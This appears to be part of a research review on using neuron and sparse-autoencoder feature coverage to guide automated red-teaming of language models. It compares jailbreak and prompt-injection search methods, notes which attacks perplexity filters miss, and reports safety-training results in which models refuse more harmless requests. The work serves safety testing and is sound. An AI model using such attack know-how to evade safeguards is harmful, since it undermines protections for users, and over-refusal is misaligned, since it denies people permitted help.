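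Some measures still do little more than count inputs. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) recorded the most active neuron in each of Llama-2's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Each of their 1,500 ordinary prompts produced a different list of neurons. Adding 500 prompts raised the number of different lists by 33.0% if they were rewordings of earlier prompts and by 33.3% if they were attacks. Since 500 is a third of 1,500, nearly every added prompt of either kind produced a new list.

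### What happens with equal numbers of prompts?

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, took suites of harmful requests from two safety benchmarks, SorryBench and ORBench-Toxic, and replaced some of the requests with other prompts, keeping the total number fixed. They measured coverage on three models of about 7 billion parameters each. The table shows the average change in coverage across five neuron-based measures, including NC, TKNC, TKNP and NLC.

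| Replacement prompts | SorryBench | ORBench-Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings of harmful requests | −0.6% | +6.7% |
| Harmless requests | +16.8% | +30.4% |
| Successful attacks | +1.6% | +0.7% |

Harmless requests raised coverage far more than successful attacks did. Most of the increase was in measures other than NC, which hardly changed because the original suites already covered at least 99% of neurons on average.

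Zhou and colleagues got a more favorable result. When they replaced 500 of their 1,500 ordinary prompts with attacks, NC in the attention layers rose by 5% to 18%, depending on the model. When they used rewordings instead, it fell by 2% to 5%. But attacks changed NC by less than 2% in the layers between the attention layers.

These results are compatible, because in both studies coverage rose most when a suite gained text unlike what it already contained. Zhou and colleagues began with ordinary prompts, so attacks were the new kind of text. Wei and colleagues began with harmful requests and took their successful attacks from the same collections, so harmless prompts were the new kind. Coverage may therefore be a reasonable indicator of variety, but a red-teamer can't tell from it whether the added variety has anything to do with harm. Neither study kept prompt length fixed, so length could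 also explain part of the differences.

### Coverage has to beat a direct search

For images, coverage-guided generation usually found fewer failures than PGD, which searches directly for mistakes. The equivalent for red-teaming is a generator rewarded only on the judge's score. If this generator finds more harmful behavior with the same number of prompts, coverage is useful only if it finds harmful behavior that the generator misses.

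The image results don't settle which search method would work better on language models. PGD can follow a gradient from almost any image, but red-teamers often have only the judge's verdict to guide them. Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeuronFuzz* that a well-defended model refuses most prompts, so these verdicts rarely show which failed attempts were promising. A signal from inside the model might therefore be more useful than it was for image classifiers, though it would not have to be coverage. A judge that gives partial scores would also help.

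Two experiments have used coverage to guide a search on language models. In one, Zhou and colleagues began with five attack prompts for Llama-2 and had GPT-4 write ten new versions of each. From each set of ten, they kept the version that added the most coverage and had GPT-4 rewrite it in the next round. In a comparison search, they chose the version to keep at random. Each search produced 250 prompts over five rounds.

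By the fifth round, the coverage-guided search had 32 successes and the random search had 12, though it is unclear whether these counts are cumulative. The guided search already led by 6 to 2 in the first round. That early lead may have been due to chance, because both searches apparently started from the same five prompts and coverage could not influence the rewriting until the second round. With so few starting prompts, an early lucky rewrite could affect all the later rounds.

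Ren and colleagues ran a larger experiment, though on ordinary language tasks rather than harmful behavior. They started with 1,000 texts and made small changes, such as replacing words with synonyms or altering the tense. If a changed text raised coverage, the guided search kept it and modified it further. The table shows how many of 10,000 generated texts were adversarial, meaning that the change altered the model's answer.

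| Guidance | Adversarial texts |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| NC | 1,604 |
| NBC | 1,815 |
| SNAC | 1,801 |
| NC, NBC and SNAC together | 2,045 |

The 4.56% gain in the study's abstract is in percentage points. In relative terms, combining the three measures produced 29% more adversarial texts than random changes did, which is a worthwhile improvement. NC alone added less than 1%.

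It is less certain that coverage caused the improvement. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the random method changes the original texts, while the guided search also changes texts it has already altered. Its changes can therefore accumulate, and a text with more changes is more likely to get a different answer. The search also keeps more altered texts when it uses three measures together, because a rise in any one is enough. A better comparison would keep altered texts at random, at the same rate as the guided search.

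Computing time matters as well. On translation and summarization tasks, the run with all three measures took about 7,700 seconds, or more than two hours. A random search could use that time to try more texts. Neither this experiment nor Zhou and colleagues' included a direct search, so neither shows whether coverage works better than one.

Wei and colleagues tested coverage as a way to choose among existing prompts. In one test, half of the prompts were harmless requests or disguised repeats, so if a tester picked half of the pool at random, about 50% of the picks would be useful. Picking by neuron-level coverage did worse, with only 25% useful on SorryBench and 38% on ORBench-Toxic. In another test, the pool contained successful and failed attacks, and coverage did slightly better than chance, scoring 0.56 where a random order would score about 0.5.

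### Strange prompts may say little about ordinary use

Harel-Canada and colleagues found that images with higher neuron coverage tended to look less natural. A similar problem seems likely with text, because a generator could activate unusual neurons by mixing languages, misspelling words or stringing together unrelated phrases. The harmless changes Ren and colleagues made, including misspellings, kept the texts close to the originals but still pushed many neurons outside their usual range.

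Whether it matters that test prompts are unrealistic depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants to know how often its chatbot will give dangerous advice to ordinary users needs prompts like the ones those users write. It would learn little from failures on garbled text. But an attacker can send any text, so a strange prompt that reliably produces harmful behavior is a security problem. The same distinction applies to image classifiers, but it matters more for a public chatbot because anyone can try to attack it.

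Other defenses can make strange prompts less important. One common filter blocks text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on Llama-2, such a filter caught about 80% of attacks that contained odd strings of characters, but less than 10% of a set of attacks that relied on ordinary-looking instructions. A search that focused on strange text could therefore mostly test attacks that the finished product already blocks.

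A team can make it harder to earn a coverage reward with nonsense. *PIPETTE* (2026), which trains a generator of prompt injections, rewards coverage only when an attack succeeds. Its coverage concerns attack strategies instead of neurons, but the rule would work for either. In the earlier formula, it would mean multiplying the two terms instead of adding them:

$$h(x) \cdot \Delta C(x)$$

If $h$ is 0 for a failed attack, broken text that leads to no harmful behavior gets no credit, however many neurons it activates. But coverage then gives no guidance before the first success, when red-teamers have the least information. The rule also doesn't exclude strange prompts that succeed, so a team interested in ordinary use would still need to measure naturalness separately.

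### The search may favor a few topics

A coverage reward could favor certain topics, much as Harel-Canada and colleagues' extended attack favored the digit 8. If questions containing computer code activated more neurons than questions about medicine, a generator might produce many questions about code and few about medicine. No experiment described here has tested this on a language model.

As with the digits, the risk is smaller if the reward counts only neurons that no earlier input has activated. But such a reward gives almost no guidance once coverage is nearly complete, as NC was in Wei and colleagues' unmodified suites.

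Direct searches also become repetitive. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) studies why trained attackers lose variety. Updating the target model's defenses during training delayed the loss, but attackers trained with and without these updates were similar by the 24th round. Its companion study, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), argues for tracking the variety of attacks as well as their success rate.

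A coverage reward might therefore reduce one kind of repetition while introducing another. It would also have to compete with simpler rewards for novelty, such as the one Beutel and colleagues used, which don't require access to the target's neurons. But *PIPETTE* found that a generator can earn those simpler rewards by rewording a few strategies, without discovering new ones.

The evidence conflicts on whether neuron-level coverage would even detect that a test suite covers a narrow range of topics. Ren and colleagues compared suites of 5,000 texts from one class with suites of the same size split between two classes. For BERT, an older language model, the second class raised NC at a threshold of 0.75 from 67.5% to 83.0%. In 30 of 33 combinations of model and measure, coverage rose with more texts and rose further with a second class, as expected.

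Wei and colleagues found no such pattern for types of harm. They built suites of 100 prompts that covered two, five or ten categories, such as violence or harassment. Average neuron-level coverage was 3.9% lower with five categories than with two, and 1.1% higher with ten than with two. The two studies' results may differ because Ren and colleagues had trained their models to distinguish the classes in question, while chatbots are not trained to distinguish a benchmark's categories of harm. Wei and colleagues' own measures, which do not count individual neurons, rose much more clearly with the number of categories.

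### Harm has no answer key

Researchers can usually tell whether an image classifier is wrong because the dataset comes with labels. Red-teamers have to judge a language model's answers without such labels, and people may disagree about whether a medical answer is dangerous or a story is offensive. An automated judge will also make mistakes.

The judge's mistakes matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose a target model gives harmful answers to 10 of 10,000 prompts, and the judge flags all 10 but also 1% of the harmless answers. It will report about 110 failures, and about 100 of them will be false alarms. A search that produces more confusing answers could therefore seem better than other searches only because the judge misclassifies its answers more often. Strange, high-coverage prompts might well produce such answers, though this is speculation.

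The difference between counting failures and finding faults also matters more in red-teaming than in testing image classifiers. Red-teamers often care most about new kinds of failure, because developers can respond to a type of attack once they know about it.

This is the best argument for trying coverage despite the image results. To test it, researchers would have to count kinds of failure. Few of the image studies did this, and neither of the guided searches on language models did.

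### A fairer experiment

A useful experiment would run several searches that use the same generator, target and judge and differ only in their reward.

| Search | Reward | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Whether any guidance helps |
| Direct | Judge's score | Whether coverage is needed to find failures |
| Direct with text novelty | Judge's score, plus a reward for differing from earlier prompts | Whether a simpler kind of variety is enough |
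| Direct with coverage | Judge's score, plus new activation coverage | Whether coverage adds anything |
| Direct with an irrelevant goal | Judge's score, plus a reward for something unrelated to harm | Whether any second goal has the same effect |

Harel-Canada and colleagues' experiment had no comparison like the last search, which uses an irrelevant goal. That goal could be a preference for certain common words, weighted to have about as much influence as coverage.

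Each search would send the target the same number of prompts, all of similar length. For example, each could send 2,000 prompts of 90 to 110 tokens, with a limit on the length of the answers. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with longer prompts, since some attacks may not fit in 110 tokens. They should also compare the searches after equal computing time, because measuring activations takes additional computation. Several independent runs of each search, with different starting prompts, would show how much of any difference between the searches is due to chance.

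People would check the judge's positive verdicts, and a sample of its negative ones, without knowing which search had produced them. They would then group the confirmed failures by the kind of harm and the method that caused it. The groups should not depend on the target's activations, which would favor the coverage search, or on the text-similarity measure that the novelty search uses. To compare methods of attack, they could usefully borrow a precaution from *AutoPI*, which replaces the goal and any names or addresses with placeholders before measuring how similar two attacks are. This keeps the same trick from looking new just because those details differ.

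The main result would be the number of different kinds of failure that each search found with its 2,000 prompts. A second comparison would use equal numbers of successes, as *AutoPI* does, because a search with more successes will tend to find more kinds. Suppose search A has 100 successes, 80 of one kind and 5 of each of four others, while search B has 20 successes spread evenly over four kinds. A has found five kinds to B's four, but a random sample of 20 of A's successes would contain only 3.7 kinds on average, so A leads only because it has more successes. A red-teamer with a fixed number of prompts should still prefer A, but the second comparison shows what a better search would need to improve.

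Testing whether coverage can show that a test suite has missed something would take a separate experiment. Researchers could collect prompts that cause known kinds of failure, then build many suites with the same number of prompts and the same total length. Some suites would contain every kind of failure and others would leave one out. If coverage were consistently lower in the incomplete suites, red-teamers could use low coverage as a sign that they had missed something. The researchers would need to repeat this for many kinds of failure, including ones that weren't used to choose the measure's settings, because red-teamers most need warning about failures they don't yet know.

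## Would counting learned features instead of neurons remove the remaining problems?

Red-teamers could count learned features instead of neurons. Researchers can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break a language model's activations down into features, many of which have a recognizable meaning, such as burglary or the Chinese language. Counting features would not remove the problems of suite size, weak baselines, strange prompts or a skew toward a few topics. It could help with the problems that come from neurons themselves, especially their tendency to respond to several unrelated things, though so far it seems to solve that problem only in part. It also adds a new problem, because the result depends on which features the autoencoder learns.

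### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder describes a long list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, then uses those features to rebuild the original list. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, give a simple version. Let $x$ be the $d$ activations that one token produces at one layer, and let $W$ be a table of learned weights with one column per feature. The encoder calculates how active each feature is, and the decoder rebuilds the activations:

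$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW), \qquad \hat{x} = zW^{\mathsf T}$$

The list $z$ is the sparse code. It is much longer than $x$, but most of its entries are zero. Training adjusts $W$ to minimize

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature activations, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Another common design drops the second term and keeps only the 50 or 100 most active features for each token.

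Suppose a layer has two neurons. Text about cats gives them activations of 0.6 and 0.8, and text about cars gives them 0.8 and −0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, a single text about cats covers both neurons, so neuron coverage (NC) is 100% even though cars are untested. If the columns of $W$ are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the text about cats has a code of (1, 0) and the text about cars has a code of (0, 1). The text about cats then covers one of the two features and leaves the feature for cars uncovered.

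Real dictionaries separate concepts less neatly. In an early study described in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), an automated method rated features as easier to interpret than neurons or random directions. But *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (Joshi, Cintas and Speakman, 2025) shows a single GPT-2 feature that is active on fish-spawning areas, transmission lines, alimony payments and alarm clocks. A test about alarm clocks would cover that feature without testing its other subjects.

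### Feature coverage

Feature coverage has the same definition as NC, with features in place of neurons. If $F$ is the set of features in the dictionary and $z_f(x)$ is the highest activation of feature $f$ on any token of prompt $x$, then

$$\mathrm{FC} = \frac{|\{f \in F : z_f(x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|F|}$$

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, used this definition with a threshold of 0 but counted only features that a language model had judged relevant to safety. Li, Wu and colleagues also counted only relevant features, and divided the count by the number that appear in a large reference dataset.

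Features have a practical advantage over neurons because they usually come with a written description. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, looked for features of Llama 3.1 8B that ten common benchmarks rarely activate. One of the least covered features was about keeping professional boundaries during roleplay. A tester who reads that description knows what kind of prompt to write.

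Covering the whole dictionary is not a sensible goal, though. Bohacek and colleagues had a language model judge which of Llama's features were relevant to each benchmark, and it selected between 4.9% and 34.5% of them. Counting only relevant features solves this problem, but the result then also depends on the language model's judgments and on the accuracy of the feature descriptions.

### More room to rise, but no fixed scale

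A single handwritten digit can activate every neuron of a small classifier at a threshold of 0, but a short prompt can activate only a small share of a language model's learned features. The Qwen team's dictionaries for its 8-billion-parameter model have about 65,000 features per layer, and the sparser version allows only 50 to be active on any token. With that version, a prompt of 100 tokens can cover at most 5,000 features in each layer, or about 8%.

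How quickly coverage rises after that depends on the dictionary. Joshi and colleagues measured the share of features that short passages from Wikipedia activated at least once:

| Model | Features in the dictionary | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 32,000 | 71.9% |
| GPT-2 | 128,000 | 39.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 65,000 | 34.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 16,000 | 96.8% |

With the larger GPT-2 dictionary, coverage fell by almost half, even though the number of active features roughly doubled, from about 23,000 to 50,000. A company that required 70% coverage would have accepted these passages with the smaller dictionary and rejected them with the larger one, although the model was the same.

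Large test suites can still reach nearly all the features. In Joshi and colleagues' tests, 8,000 to 16,000 prompts (the published prompt count is inconsistent) covered more than 99% of the features in several dictionaries for a model's first layer, while coverage in deeper layers stayed lower. Bohacek and colleagues found that only 314 features, about 1% of the dictionary, were missing from all ten benchmarks. Most of the others had low coverage and a few had high coverage, but a measure that records only whether a feature has ever been active would not show this imbalance.

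Counting features also leaves the threshold a free choice. Li, Wu and colleagues tried six values between 0 and 4 when using features to generate training data. The resulting model improved as the threshold rose from 1 to 2, probably because weak activations are often noise, but got worse at 4, where too few features were left. A red-teamer would need known failures to find a good threshold by the same trial and error.

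Slower saturation may not make coverage better at predicting failures, since NC did poorly on image classifiers even at thresholds where it could still rise.

### Splitting and absorption

The size of the dictionary also changes what the features mean. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary may replace a feature for punctuation marks with separate features for question marks, periods and commas. It also cites an experiment in which researchers doubled the size of a dictionary and found that only a third of the features in the larger one represented new concepts. The rest resembled features in the smaller one.

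*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small splits one position attribute, which has only two possible values, across at least ten features. Each feature is active on a small set of prompts with no obvious common meaning, and the sets barely overlap. A test suite could therefore test the attribute thoroughly and still leave most of these features uncovered.

This is another reason to expect a skew toward certain topics. If a dictionary has 40 features for violence and 4 for fraud, a search rewarded for each new feature can get ten times as much reward from violence as from fraud. The difference might be unrelated to how many ways the model can fail on either topic.

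Feature absorption is a related problem in which a general feature stays inactive on some of the cases it should include. In an example from *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a feature for words that start with S is not active on "short". The training objective encourages this when "short" has its own feature, because that feature can also carry the information about the first letter. Leaving the general feature off then makes the code sparser without making the reconstruction worse.

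Researchers usually measure both problems with the first letters of words, because the right answer is known. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers first find the features that best identify a letter. They record splitting if an additional feature raises the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by more than 0.03. For absorption, they count the words on which the main features fail to detect the letter. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. The rates for concepts such as fraud or self-harm could be quite different.

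Training the dictionary with a strong enough penalty on active features may limit splitting. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), the number of features in small networks leveled off as the dictionary grew, but it kept rising when the penalty was ten times weaker. The paper also argues that comparisons remain valid when researchers use identical settings. By the same reasoning, a tester can compare the coverage of two suites only if both are measured with the same dictionary.

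A dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly and still not be the right one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when all the activations lie along a single line, infinitely many autoencoders can reconstruct them perfectly, and two of these can have features that point in almost unrelated directions. This is an extreme case, because real activations vary in many directions. Still, it would be wise to check that a coverage result holds for more than one dictionary.

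### What the dictionary never learned

Some of the model's behavior is lost in reconstruction. One way to measure the loss is to replace the model's activations with the rebuilt ones and see how much worse it becomes at predicting text. Let $E$ be the model's usual prediction error, $E_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ its error with rebuilt activations, and $E_0$ its error when zeros replace the activations. The loss recovered, one of the measures in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), is then

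$$\frac{E_0 - E_{\mathrm{SAE}}}{E_0 - E}$$

If the three errors are 3.0, 3.2 and 10, the loss recovered is about 97%. This figure is an average over ordinary text, so an autoencoder could lose everything the model uses for one rare and dangerous behavior and hardly change it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* suggests that much of the reconstruction error consists of features the dictionary has not learned, which it calls "dark matter".

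An autoencoder can also reconstruct its input well with a poor dictionary. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports an experiment on artificial data, where the true features were known. In 200 training runs, no autoencoder recovered all of them, although the reconstructions were nearly perfect. Artificial data can't show how much is missing from a dictionary for a real language model, and nobody has a list of that model's true features to check against.

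Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their method can find gaps only for concepts in the dictionary. This limitation matters most for failures that nobody expects. If a new kind of attack depends on something the autoencoder never learned, coverage could reach 100% without any test of that attack.

Wei and colleagues measured a similar effect without a sparse autoencoder. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most, to extract 64 directions from a model's activations on 100 harmful prompts. They then measured test suites' coverage of these directions. When the 100 prompts came from two categories of harm, suites from two other categories scored about 25% lower than suites from the original two. Wei and colleagues count this as a success because it shows that their measure responds to the intended subject. It is a drawback for a red-teamer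 looking for an unforeseen kind of harm, because the measure gives lower scores to the prompts that would find it.

A sparse autoencoder trained on general text should be less narrow. *Position* (2025) argues that such autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones, which is encouraging for red-teaming. But the concepts they discover are unknown only to the researcher, because they are already in the autoencoder's dictionary.

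### Failures that activate no new feature

Attacks on image classifiers can succeed with almost no new coverage. None of the studies described here has repeated that experiment with features, but two failures in *Qwen-Scope* show how attacks on a language model could also succeed with almost no new feature coverage.

In the first, a model sometimes slips into Chinese in the middle of an English answer. A Chinese-language feature becomes more active in the tokens before the switch, and suppressing it makes switches rarer. Any ordinary prompt in Chinese would cover this feature without revealing the failure, which occurs only when the feature is active during an answer in another language. A tester who recorded activations on the prompts but not on the answers might miss the feature.

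In the second, a model gets stuck repeating itself. The team found features that cause this and expected normal repetition to involve different ones. But the same features are also active during normal repetition, including when a user asks the model to repeat a question. A harmless test would therefore cover them. The failure may differ in how strongly and for how long these features are active, and a measure with a single threshold discards that information.

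A tester could try to catch failures like the first by counting pairs of features that are active together. For $n$ features there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 10,000 features give 49,995,000. If 50 features are active on each token, one token covers 1,225 pairs, and covering all of them would take at least 40,813 tokens, about the length of a short book, even if no pair occurred twice. The main difficulty is that common pairs occur constantly, while many others may never occur in sensible text, and the tester can't tell which of the missing ones matter. Groups of three are even harder to cover, since 10,000 features give about 167 billion of them.

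Using fewer directions keeps the number of pairs manageable. Wei and colleagues' 64 directions form only 2,016 pairs. On SorryBench, their starting suites covered 45% of these pairs for Vicuna and 48% for Llama-2, but essentially all of them for Qwen-2.5, probably because all three models had the same threshold. Pair coverage was therefore useless for comparing suites on Qwen-2.5.

Some single concepts also need several features. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined 15 concepts in photographs and reviews. With ReLU autoencoders, a combination of features identified 13 of the concepts better than any single feature. When the comparison also included autoencoders that keep only the most active features, a single feature was best for 12 of the 15. The type of autoencoder therefore partly determines how much a tester loses by counting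 features one at a time.

### Choosing prompts

Wei and colleagues' 64 directions provide the most direct evidence that learned directions can help red-teamers. Unlike neuron-level coverage, average coverage of these directions fell when harmless requests replaced some of a suite's harmful prompts, by 4.9% on SorryBench and 9.6% on ORBench-Toxic. When successful attacks replaced some of the harmful prompts instead, it rose by 3.3% and 11.3%, respectively.

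Counting directions also worked better for selecting prompts. In the test where neuron-level coverage had picked mostly harmless requests and disguised repeats, 75% of the prompts picked by the measures that count each direction on its own were useful on SorryBench, and 66% were on ORBench-Toxic. From the pool of attacks, 70% of which had failed, the same measures picked an average of 113.7 successful ones, against 88.7 for neuron-level coverage. Their picks covered 38.1 categories of harm, compared with 33.1.

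Each method picked the same number of prompts, but Wei and colleagues describe no control for length. They also extracted the directions from the same benchmarks that supplied the test prompts, which gave their measures an advantage. They compared these measures only with neuron-level coverage, a weak baseline. A harmfulness classifier combined with a simple check for repeated wording might have filtered out the harmless requests and repeats just as well.

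The Qwen team used sparse autoencoder features to estimate how far a benchmark could be cut without changing the ranking of models. Across 17 benchmarks, their estimate had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the redundancy they measured by testing 26 versions of a model. The result is promising, but both quantities tend to rise with the number of questions in a benchmark, so size could account for some of the correlation. The team mentions exceptions, such as a benchmark with 26,529 questions and relatively little redundancy.

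### Writing prompts to activate missing features

Two teams have used feature coverage to generate text, both to train models rather than to find failures. Li, Wu and colleagues looked for relevant features that a small starting dataset did not activate, had a language model write examples for each one, and kept the examples that activated it. A model they trained on the new data to detect toxic requests scored 62.6, on a scale where 100 is perfect. A model trained on data from the best of seven other methods scored 58.8. Each score has a margin of about 4 points, so the lead is uncertain.

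Their more useful experiment fixed the number of generated examples at 200 and varied the share of missing features the examples covered, from 30% to 100%. Detection improved at each step, so the number of examples can't explain the gain. Longer examples might explain it, since they counted a feature as active if it was active on any token, and they describe no control for length. Across the datasets they compared, feature coverage correlated with the detection score at 0.95, while measures of variety in wording, grammar and meaning correlated only weakly. This is the strongest result for feature coverage so far, but a dataset that teaches a model to recognize toxic requests won't necessarily make a chatbot fail.

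The Qwen team applied a similar method to safety training. They generated prompts from the descriptions of safety features and kept only those that activated the intended feature. The prompts reached 99.74% coverage of the target features, as expected from this selection. Qwen3-8B's performance after training on the resulting data is a better test of the method. In the table, every row includes the same general training data, and the safety score is 100 minus the average of the two error rates.

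| Safety examples added | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Safety score | Math score (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75 | 79.00 |
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75 | 73.71 |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 generated without feature targets | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00 | 74.45 |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 generated for missing features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75 | 77.03 |

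Targeting missing features raised the safety score by 5.75 points over the other generated data, with the same number of examples. But the whole gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests, and attacks succeeded 24% of the time instead of 20%. The team does not say whether it matched prompt lengths, and it acknowledges that coverage alone does not guarantee better behavior.

### Is a language model easier to repair?

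The results for Qwen3-8B suggest that further training may not repair a language model any more cleanly than retraining repairs an image classifier. Training on the 8,000 existing safety examples cut successful attacks from 73% to 22%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 3.5% to 34.5%, and the math score fell by more than 5 points. Some retrained classifiers similarly improved on one kind of image and got worse on another.

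Retraining may affect language models differently. Retraining a classifier on a misclassified image teaches it the correct label for that image, whereas a language model can learn one response to many kinds of attack. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026), for example, pairs every attack prompt in its safety training data with a standard refusal. The Qwen team also cites research suggesting that safety training links refusal to a concept of harm the model already has. If so, a few examples might fix many failures at once, but they could just as easily make the model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

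A more targeted repair had smaller side effects. To stop models from switching languages, the Qwen team added a training penalty for activating the features of the unwanted language. In most of their tests, this cut the switches by more than half. For the Qwen3-8B version trained on 110,000 examples to avoid Chinese, the share of answers with a switch fell only from 0.83% to 0.62%, and scores on seven other benchmarks changed by between −2.88 and +2.40 points compared with ordinary training. The repair relied on knowing which features were responsible, which red-teamers often won't know when they first find a failure.

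No study described here compares how easily language models and classifiers can be repaired. There is also no evidence on whether a language model's failures are more useful for further training when they activate new features. Yang and colleagues ran that comparison for images and found no significant difference. The Qwen experiment comes closest for language models, but its two sets of generated examples differed in how the team wrote and filtered them as well as in coverage.
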